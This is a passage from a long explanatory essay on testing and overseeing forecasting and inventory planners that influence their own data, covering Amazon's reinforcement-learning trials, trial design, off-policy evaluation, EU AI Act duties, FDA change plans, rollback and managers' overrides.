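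With 80,000 products, a million candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.01. If the records had no gaps, the backtest would be off by at most about 1% of the widest possible range of total profit. This bound holds for all million rules at once, including whichever looks best, so it also limits the optimizer's curse. But 1% of the widest possible range can be a lot of money if a few products earn far more than the rest.

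Adding products doesn't reduce ε. If ε is 0.05, the limit is about 6% with 80,000 products and stays above 5% however many more the retailer adds. The proof also assumes that products are independent and that the planner has no influence on demand, prices or lead times. The formula has no term for the error if either assumption is false.

### A 23% gain in the backtest and 12% less stock in the trial

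The backtest covered 80,000 products, with 104 weeks of data for training and the last 19 weeks for testing. Madeka and colleagues scored each planner by its reward, which is sales revenue minus the cost of buying stock, as a percentage of the reward possible with perfect foresight. The learned planner scored 79.27 and the newsvendor rule 65.48. Madeka and colleagues report this as a 23% improvement, but the improvement calculated from these scores is 21%. A newsvendor rule adjusted for typical lead times scored 74.25, so the learned planner beat the best simple rule by only 7%.

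Madeka and colleagues then ran a randomised trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Some products got the learned planner and the others kept Amazon's production system, which also used a newsvendor rule. The learned planner held 12% less stock (±6 percentage points), with no detectable change in revenue.

Reward can rise sharply while revenue stays the same, because reward subtracts the cost of stock. Suppose a retailer earns $100 in revenue and spends $60 on stock, for a reward of $40. If it spends only $51 on stock and still earns $100, its reward rises by 22.5% to $49.

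But the trial doesn't confirm the gain in reward. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) reports a 15.2% reduction in stock and no significant change in reward for the same trial. The backtest had also simplified supply by assuming that suppliers filled every order completely, setting no limits on order sizes, and drawing lead times from a forecast.

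Holding less stock without a detectable loss of revenue is still a useful result. But the published table gives no margin of error for revenue, so readers can't tell how large a loss the trial could have missed.

### Checking two simulators against real trials

In Madeka and colleagues' simulator, each order arrives complete after a random delay. In practice, a supplier may send 75 of the 100 units ordered, or split the order between several shipments. Purchasing software may also round an order up to a full case before sending it. Andaz and colleagues built a second simulator that learned these patterns from purchase orders for 250,000 products.

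They ran both simulators on data from the 26-week trial. The real reduction in stock fell within the new simulator's margin of error, which is good evidence that this simulator models stock levels well. They then trained a planner in the new simulator and tested it in two more randomised trials, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. The table compares the planner with newsvendor-type rules.

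| Test of the new planner | Reward | Stock held | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest in the new simulator | +17.8% | not given | not given |
| First trial | +3.5% | +11.1% | +3.4% |
| Second trial | +2.7% | +3.3% | +1.8% |

The real gains in reward were at most a fifth of the simulated gain. The tests covered different products and periods, so the gap doesn't measure the simulator's error exactly. Part of the gap probably arises because the new planner was trained in the same simulator that scored it. A planner trained in the older simulator gained only 9.6% in the same backtest.

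The backtest predicted stock levels more accurately than profit. For the second trial, Andaz and colleagues chose a version they expected to hold about as much stock as the production system, and it held 3.3% more.

They also used that trial to check whether the model of arrivals still worked for the new planner's orders, which differed from those in the model's training data. The model's errors were about the same for products managed by either planner. Its forecasts of how much stock would arrive had become less accurate since the backtest in both groups, so the new planner's unusual orders were probably not the cause.

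### When placement changes demand

The assumption that demand is exogenous is harder to defend when a planner also decides where to store goods. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from work at Amazon. The current planner puts ten units of a product in New York and none in Los Angeles. Four customers in Los Angeles each order one, so all four units travel across the country. A new planner would put five in each city and ship the four locally. If past planners always favoured New York, the records contain no example of an even split.

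Placement also changes what customers see. A shopper in Los Angeles might get an offer of next-day delivery instead of a longer wait, and be more likely to buy. Savorgnan and colleagues propose replaying individual page views to allow for this:

1. For each past visit, Amazon's own software works out the delivery date it would have offered with the new placement.
2. A statistical model estimates whether that visitor would have bought, given the new date and what the visitor actually did.
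3. Amazon's order-assignment software chooses a warehouse for each simulated order, and the stock there falls by one.

Suppose 20% of visitors buy when the site offers two-day delivery and 30% buy when it offers next-day delivery. The method assumes that anyone who bought with the slower offer would also have bought with the faster one. Of every 100 visitors offered two-day delivery, 80 didn't buy, and 10 of those would have bought with next-day delivery. Each past non-buyer therefore becomes a buyer in the replay with probability 10/80, or 12.5%.

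The replay must process all products together, because putting two items in one box changes the cost of shipping both. The replay is too slow and resource-intensive for training a planner, because it calls Amazon's own software. Savorgnan and colleagues therefore trained a faster model on past records to predict which warehouses will ship the orders and at what cost. The model did well on later data from Amazon's existing placement. Savorgnan and colleagues have not yet reported how well it predicts the results of a different placement, which a new planner would need.

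Other recent work keeps the older assumption. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, also from Amazon, treat demand as independent of stock levels after correcting for lost sales. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a planner that by October 2025 restocked every product Alibaba itself sold on its Tmall site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. They trained it on replayed histories with fixed lead times. For days when a product sold out, they estimated demand from the time it ran out.

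Xie and colleagues take the planner's success after launch as a sign that those estimates were good enough, but this is weak evidence. Alibaba judges the planner by the share of days that end in a stockout and the ratio of stock to sales. The first measure counts a stockout day the same whether the shop turned away one customer or fifty.

### Reweighting past decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses the results of an older planner's decisions to estimate how a new planner would perform. Unlike a replay, it doesn't need to assume that orders leave demand unchanged, but the older planner must have chosen partly at random, with known probabilities.

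Suppose a heater shop placed either a large or a small order each week. It chose the large order with probability 0.8 in cold weeks and 0.2 in mild weeks.

| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cold weeks | 40 weeks, average profit $200 | 10 weeks, average profit $150 |
| 50 mild weeks | 10 weeks, average profit $90 | 40 weeks, average profit $100 |

A simple comparison gives an average of $178 for large orders and $110 for small ones. This exaggerates the benefit of large orders, because the shop mostly placed them in cold weeks, when heaters sell well anyway. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this in the same way as dividing crime counts by patrol shares, by giving more weight to choices that the old planner seldom made:

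estimated profit = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ).

For each of the n weeks, r is the profit, a is the order and x is the weather. The old planner chose that order in that weather with probability p, and the new planner would choose it with probability π.

To evaluate a planner that always places large orders, we weight each cold week with a large order by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each mild week with a large order by 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is (40 × 1.25 × 200 + 10 × 5 × 90)/100 = $145. The same method gives $125 for always ordering small, so the real difference is $20, not $68. It also gives $150 for ordering large in cold weeks and small in mild ones, even though the shop never followed that rule consistently.

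The method can't evaluate a choice that was never made. That includes small orders in cold weeks if the shop never placed any, and an even split between New York and Los Angeles if no past planner at Amazon tried it. Very rare choices are nearly as hard to evaluate. When a choice had a 1% probability, each result counts 100 times, so one lucky week can dominate the estimate.

Stock that carries over makes testing even harder, because a week's profit then depends on a sequence of orders. If a planner chose between two orders at random each week, the chance of any particular 26-week sequence would be about one in 67 million. Madeka and colleagues' replay avoids this problem, but only by assuming that orders don't affect demand.

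### Products that compete for space and customers

A trial can test actions that no earlier planner took. Randomly assigning products to the new or old planner makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. *ORPR* (2025) reports a 30-day field test at the Chinese retailer JD.com that used comparison products matched on demand and stock turnover instead of random assignment. Matched products can still differ in other ways, such as whether a promotion is coming up.

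Randomised trials are vulnerable to interference, which occurs when the treatment of one product affects the results of another. Suppose a warehouse has room for 160 units and stocks two products, each with weekly demand for 100. The old planner orders 80 of each. The new planner orders 100 of each, but the warehouse cuts both orders to 80 to make them fit. Total sales are 160 with either planner.

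A trial then gives one product the new planner and leaves the other on the old one. The orders are 100 and 80 units, and the warehouse cuts each by 10 to make them fit. The products sell 90 and 70, so the new planner appears to raise sales by 29% when it would add nothing.

Substitute products can cause the same error. If the old planner lets one brand of heater run out, some customers will buy another brand that the new planner has kept in stock. The trial counts those sales as the new planner's gain, although the customers would have bought a heater anyway. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites an email marketing experiment on eBay as evidence of interference. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which the bias from interference was as large as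 the effect itself.

### Three ways to randomise a stock trial

Chen and colleagues compare three designs for testing a new forecasting method when products share a warehouse:

- **Item-level:** each product gets one method at random and keeps it throughout the trial.
- **Switchback:** all products use the same method in any one period, and the retailer picks that method at random each period.
- **Pairwise:** the retailer picks a method at random for every product in every period.

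In a switchback, products don't compete with products on the other method, but leftover stock carries over from one period to the next. Suppose the new method leaves 20 unsold units of a product each week, the old one leaves 5, and each unit cost $10. If the retailer used the new method every week, it would start each week with $200 of stock it didn't have to buy, compared with $50 under the old method. In a switchback, both methods start with the same mix of leftovers, so the trial misses $150 a week of the new method's benefit. If the true gain were $200 a week, the trial would measure only $50.

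The direction of the bias depends on what the new forecasts improve.

| Improvement in the forecasts | Item-level | Switchback | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are no longer so far below demand on average | Overstates the gain when space is tight | Understates the gain | Estimates no more than item-level, and may understate the gain |
| They have the same average but smaller errors | About right with many products | Overstates the gain | Overstates the gain |

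The switchback's bias reverses in the second row because more precise forecasts leave less unsold stock. In the trial, the old method starts each period with less leftover stock than it would if it were used throughout, so it has to buy more and looks worse than it is.

Chen and colleagues proved these results for a simplified warehouse in which orders arrive immediately and demand is equally likely to take any value within a range. They found the same biases when they simulated trials with sales data from 898 Chinese fresh-food stores and included customers who switched products during a stockout. Switchback estimates also varied the most when the forecasts differed in their average, because a seven-day trial has only seven periods to randomise.

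They recommend item-level trials when there is plenty of space or when the two methods have similar average errors. They prefer the pairwise design when space is tight and the average errors differ. They advise caution with switchbacks for stock. In a real supply chain with lead times of several weeks, one period's orders would affect many later periods, so carryover could be a bigger problem than in their model.

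Interference matters less if a company only needs to know whether to launch a change. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies trials that randomise customers who compete for a limited supply, such as holiday lodgings. If a change can only raise bookings or only lower them, however many lodgings are free, then a total effect of zero means the change does nothing at all. A standard test therefore gives false positives no more often than it should, and it detects real effects better than methods that remove the bias. The company still needs an unbiased estimate to compare the gain with the cost of launching.

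In the warehouse with room for 160 units, however, a standard test could recommend a launch that brings no benefit. The trial there randomised products, and the new planner changed each product's sales without increasing the total.

Amazon's trials also randomised by product. They covered at most tens of thousands of items out of many millions, so the products on the new planner probably took little space from the others. For the same reason, the trials can't show what would happen if every product used the new planner and competed for the same space.

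Any trial should score planners on profit or patients' outcomes, not on forecast error, which a planner can lower by steering.

### Holding some cases back

A company or hospital also needs to monitor a planner after launch. Ordinary accuracy checks can mislead because they may count a warning as wrong when it prevented the harm it predicted, or a forecast as right when it caused the outcome it predicted. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend measuring how well a model forecasts the outcome under each treatment in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). In their example, a model predicts hospital readmission, and doctors choose whether to schedule a follow-up appointment for a patient they discharge.

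A hospital can decide when to raise an alarm by tracking the model's average accuracy, its accuracy within chosen groups, or whether its forecasts are too extreme for any kind of patient. The last standard is the strictest and can detect a problem soonest, but it can also trigger an alarm over a very small group or a fault that was there from the start.

The most reliable data come from a randomised holdout, a group of cases that the planner's recommendation doesn't affect. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients a month, each with a 40% risk of readmission without a follow-up appointment and a 20% risk with one. If the hospital withholds the appointment from ten random flagged patients a month, 120 patients will have gone without one after a year. The hospital can then estimate the untreated risk to within about nine percentage points, but about 24 more of those patients will have been readmitted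 than if all had had appointments.

Randomly withholding appointments from flagged patients is hard to justify if doctors already know that the appointments work. It is easier to justify if nobody knows whether they work, or if there are too few for every flagged patient, since some patients would then miss out anyway. For a retailer, a holdout usually costs only money.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) offers an alternative that compares forecasts with outcomes among similar patients whom doctors chose not to treat, so the hospital doesn't have to withhold treatment for the test. This works if doctors' choices depend only on recorded facts, or if any bias in those choices stays constant over time. It works poorly if doctors treat nearly everyone in the group for whom the model has become inaccurate, because few untreated patients remain to reveal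 the error.

A long-running holdout can also reveal slow damage from retraining, such as the airline's falling revenue or the salad shop's shrinking orders. The retailer has to keep the old planner's training data separate, because if both planners retrain on pooled sales, the new planner's mistakes will also affect the held-back products.

### Finding drift that the planner caused

Standard drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change but can't tell whether the planner caused the change. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a method called CheckerBoard, which overrides the model for some cases:

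1. Divide the cases into bands by one feature, such as price.
2. Forecast "yes" for alternate bands and "no" for the rest, whatever the model would have forecast.
3. After a set number of cases, swap the forecasts.
4. Test whether the number of cases in each band rises or falls with the forecast it received.

A cold snap or a new fashion is unlikely to follow the timing of the swaps, so a change that does is probably due to the forecasts. In the experiments, longer periods between swaps made the method more sensitive, and overriding a smaller share of cases made it less so. Depending on the settings, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this rate promising, but it is high for a test with a nominal 1% error rate. They used artificial data and real datasets to which they had added the feedback themselves, so the method still needs to be tested on a working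 planner.

It also requires deliberately wrong forecasts, which would be unacceptable for a patient at risk of sepsis. A retailer could use a milder version, raising the forecasts for a random half of its products by 10% for a month and then doing the same for the other half. If sales rise each time in the half with the higher forecasts, and neither half runs out of stock, the planner is creating some of the demand it forecasts.

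### What to record

These tests depend on records that many systems don't keep. For each decision, an organisation should store the forecast, the model version, the recommended action, the probability with which the planner chose it, and what staff or other software did. Suppose a planner recommends ordering 100 heaters, a manager changes the order to 150, and the shop sells 140. Without a record of the override, an evaluation would wrongly credit the planner with the manager's better decision.

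Software can change an order too. Andaz and colleagues found that a retailer often receives more than its planner recommended, because other programs round orders up to meet suppliers' minimums. The records should therefore separate the recommended order, the order sent and the quantity received. They should also mark the hours when a product was out of stock.

Staff may use a model only for difficult cases, or for patients it wasn't designed for. Feng and colleagues list both as sources of bias, so a hospital also needs records of the cases in which nobody consulted the model. The table shows which failures each test can reveal.

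| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration in use | Sudden large errors and faulty data | Self-fulfilling forecasts, unrecorded demand and harm to patients |
| Backtest | Rules that would have failed under past demand; erratic orders, if repeated many times | Effects of orders on demand, and suppliers' reactions |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | Poor choices among actions already tried at random | Results of actions never tried, and of long sequences of orders |
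| Item-level trial | Backtest gains that don't appear in practice | Competition for space, substitution between products and damage that builds up slowly |
| Switchback trial | Effects of using one planner for all products at once | Effects that carry over into later periods |
| Pairwise trial | Differences between planners when space is tight, often with less bias than an item-level trial | Part of the effects of competition and carryover |
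| Randomised holdout | Lasting harm or benefit, including slow damage from retraining | Rare disasters, and effects that spread to the holdout |
| Deliberate changes to forecasts | Outcomes that move with the forecast | Weak or delayed effects, and whether an effect is harmful |
| Records of forecasts, actions and overrides | Human or software changes that hide the planner's mistakes | What would have happened after a different decision |

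## Legal duties and limits on automatic action

Retailers are mostly free to decide whether to run these tests or keep these records, but Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these developers must remove the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the data the system later takes in, or reduce that risk as far as possible. They must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures", which the article doesn't specify.

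The duty applies only to systems that continue to learn. Article 15 leaves it unclear whether that includes a model that its owner refits offline every month and releases as a new version. It clearly excludes a model that never changes, even if its forecasts are self-fulfilling. Yet the cancer centre that stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours harmed them before it retrained its model.

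The word "biased" also limits the duty, but Article 15 doesn't define it. A related provision on sensitive personal data, in the European Union's amending law *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), suggests a meaning. It refers to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". By that standard, a salad shop's shrinking orders would not count. The cancer centre's retrained model is a harder case. It harms patients, but its forecasts match what happens to them, so a developer could argue that the forecasts aren't biased.

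The same law postponed the duty, which had been due to start applying in August 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Systems released before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a change of design. If it doesn't count, a private hospital could keep retraining an older system on data the system has altered without becoming subject to the duty.

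### Which planners the duty covers

Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Ordinary stock planning is not in any of them, but a warehouse planner could come under employment if it assigned tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour.

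For traffic and electricity, the legal duties depend mainly on whether the AI is a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that only inform people or improve efficiency from this category. The table combines the guidelines' examples with the rules for medical software and stock planning.

| Planner | Likely status | Reason |
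|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | High-risk | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing anything | Not high-risk | It only provides information |
| Forecasts electricity demand to run a grid efficiently | Not high-risk | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts grid imbalances and influences electricity traders | Not high-risk | The Commission sees no direct link to harm |
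| Recommends whether a person should get a public benefit | High-risk | It evaluates an individual case |
| Finds the relevant rules for a benefits official | Exempt | It only prepares for the decision |
| Recommends medical treatment | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Product-safety law covers it |
| Orders a shop's stock | Not high-risk | Annex III doesn't list it |

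The imbalance forecast is performative, meaning that it can influence the outcome it predicts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) accept that errors in the forecast could mislead traders and disrupt the electricity supply, but still leave the system out of the high-risk class. The Commission published the draft in May, and this classification may not survive the July 2026 amendment, under which a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The guidelines also acknowledge that they will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

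The draft also limits the infrastructure category to operators that a national government has designated as critical. Software that adjusts traffic lights could therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another. A navigation app that only suggests routes would probably fall outside the category everywhere, even if it sent thousands of drivers down the same street.

Police patrol allocation is a more serious gap because it is one of the clearest cases of biased outputs shaping later inputs. The law-enforcement entries in Annex III concern individuals, for example their risk of offending, so software that forecasts only where crime will happen appears to be outside them.

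Medical systems could lose some of the protection. The European Union's amendment lets the Commission limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Protection against feedback loops will depend largely on whether the Commission checks that medical-device law covers data altered by a device's own use.

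The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as death or serious damage to property. This definition suits a sudden failure better than a slow feedback loop. In the radiotherapy example, twenty more patients died, but nobody could have traced any one death to the model.

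### Approving updates in advance

If a regulator assesses a learning system only once, the assessment will soon be out of date, but reassessing the system after every update would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which Congress gave a legal basis in 2022. A manufacturer describes its planned updates when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application.

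Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Under a similar EU rule, as given in Osborne Clarke's text, a change that the provider planned in its first assessment is not a "substantial modification".

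None of the FDA's four headings specifically covers data that the device has altered. A manufacturer could address the problem under data management, but a plan that looks rigorous can still miss it. Suppose a model flags patients whose risk of readmission is above 30%, and the hospital gives them follow-up appointments. The appointments cut one group's risk from 40% to 20%. The manufacturer then retrains the model on the new records, and the model now predicts a 20% risk for that group. A test on other recent records confirms the figure, so the update passes. The hospital then stops flagging the group, the appointments end, and the risk returns to 40%.

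The test failed because it used records with the same flaw as the training data. A better plan would require the manufacturer to record which patients received extra care because of a forecast, and to check the new model's estimate of what their risk would have been without that care. Advance approval can keep updates within agreed limits, but it would protect against feedback only if it included such a requirement.

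### Spending limits, staged release and rollback

Companies also set their own limits on what software can do without permission. Microsoft's documentation for Business Central, its accounting and stock software for smaller firms, describes a purchase approval limit for each user. Requests above the limit go to someone with more authority. The documentation shows that this control is available but does not show that it prevents losses.

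A limit on each order doesn't limit total spending. If a retailer requires approval above $1,000 and its planner raises 10,000 orders from $900 to $990 each, the retailer spends an extra $900,000 without anyone having to approve it. A cap on total spending would catch this, and budget caps reduced costs in the Beer Game experiments with ordering agents. But no spending cap would catch the salad shop's problem, because its orders kept getting smaller. A retailer also needs an alert for orders that fall steadily or stay unusually low.

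Amazon recommends releasing new software in stages. In *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, the Amazon engineer Clare Liguori describes a process that updates a small part of a service first, watches for errors, and automatically restores the old version if they appear. A typical release waits at least an hour after the first stage and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. The article describes Amazon's practice but doesn't compare failure rates with and without it.

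Those waiting times suit faults that appear within hours. If a stock planner's suppliers take six weeks to deliver, a 12-hour wait can reveal a crash or an absurd order but not whether the planner orders well. Rollback is also less complete for a planner. The retailer can restore the old model in minutes, but six weeks of orders may already be on the way, and the recent sales records reflect the new model's stock levels. The retailer therefore also needs to restore or separate the data, so that the old model doesn't retrain on the results of the new model's decisions.

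According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. While handling 212 customer orders, its system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The account involved had a $2 million position limit, but the software didn't enforce it. Staff tried a rollback, which made the problem worse because it removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Knight's software was not a forecasting planner, but a planner with an unenforced budget and an untested rollback would have the same weaknesses.

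US securities rules already required firms like Knight to have automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits. The EU's feedback duty is much less specific, and the AI Act places no equivalent duty on companies that plan ordinary inventory.

### What happens when managers override the software

Human approval is the most common answer to worries about automatic action. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but oversight doesn't replace the Act's other duties. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that a system can be high-risk under the draft guidelines even if people are involved in its decisions.

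Many companies don't have time to approve every order. If a planning system proposes 5,000 orders a day and a manager spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take almost 42 hours. A company can send only unusual orders for review, but then the software's criteria for unusual orders determine which mistakes people see.

Field evidence is mixed on whether human changes improve forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared software forecasts with the versions that staff had adjusted, using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests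 that staff were too optimistic.

Judging the downward adjustments by their accuracy may make them look better than they were. If a manager cuts a forecast from 100 to 80 and the shop stocks only 80, it can sell at most 80, so the lower forecast will look right even if 100 people wanted the product. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that people make many needless changes than it does that cutting forecasts raises profit.

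Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven stocking tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* reports that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The effect varied with the product's stage in its life cycle, so the average shouldn't be applied to every product. Because the experiment measured profit itself, it is still the most direct evidence here against letting managers change orders freely.

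Supermarket managers did better in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010). The study used data on 19,417 item-store combinations from five shops in one chain. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones to allow for the work of unpacking and shelving goods, which the software had ignored. Van Donselaar and colleagues then designed a rule that learned from these changes. By their estimates, it spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same stock.

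These studies measure the changes people made, but a safeguard also has to catch serious software errors. The best evidence on that comes from outside logistics. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against information from the calls and case records. A manager who sees only the planner's forecast and last week's sales has much less information for judging the forecast.

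### When an override adds another feedback loop

An override adds information when the manager knows something relevant that isn't in the planner's data, such as a road closure next week or a large order a customer has promised by phone. If the manager reacts to the same sales figures the planner uses, the override can count the same evidence twice. In the earlier bullwhip example, one busy week raised demand from 100 heaters to 140, and the shop's forecasting rule set the order at 160. A manager who noticed the same busy week and added 20 would raise the order to 180, and the wholesaler would see an increase of 80 caused by 40 extra sales.

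Overrides can also create the sales that seem to justify them. The heater retailer whose full shelves attracted buyers had settled at a forecast of 112 and a stock of 140. If a manager then starts adding 10% to every stock level, the fuller shelves attract more buyers, the planner raises its forecast and stock level in response, and the manager adds 10% to the new level. The loop settles at a forecast of about 119 and a stock of about 164. The manager appears to have been right because sales have risen by 7 a week, but the shop is holding 24 more heaters to get those sales.

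Software that learns from managers' changes, as van Donselaar and colleagues' rule did, could make this habit permanent. It should therefore learn from a change only if the company knows why the manager made it and has checked that it helped. Avoiding shelving work on a busy day is a good reason to move an order to a quieter one, and the company can add the labor cost of shelving to the planner. The software should not learn from changes that reflect only a general preference for full shelves, because that preference is not new information.

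These studies support giving managers a narrower role than approving every order, although none tested this as a complete policy. Managers would make fewer small changes and would have to state what fact the planner had missed. Where the stakes are low, the company could also reject a random tenth of the proposed overrides and compare the profits on those orders with the profits on the orders that managers changed. After a year, a retailer with 200 proposed overrides a month would have 240 unchanged orders and 2,160 changed ones to compare.
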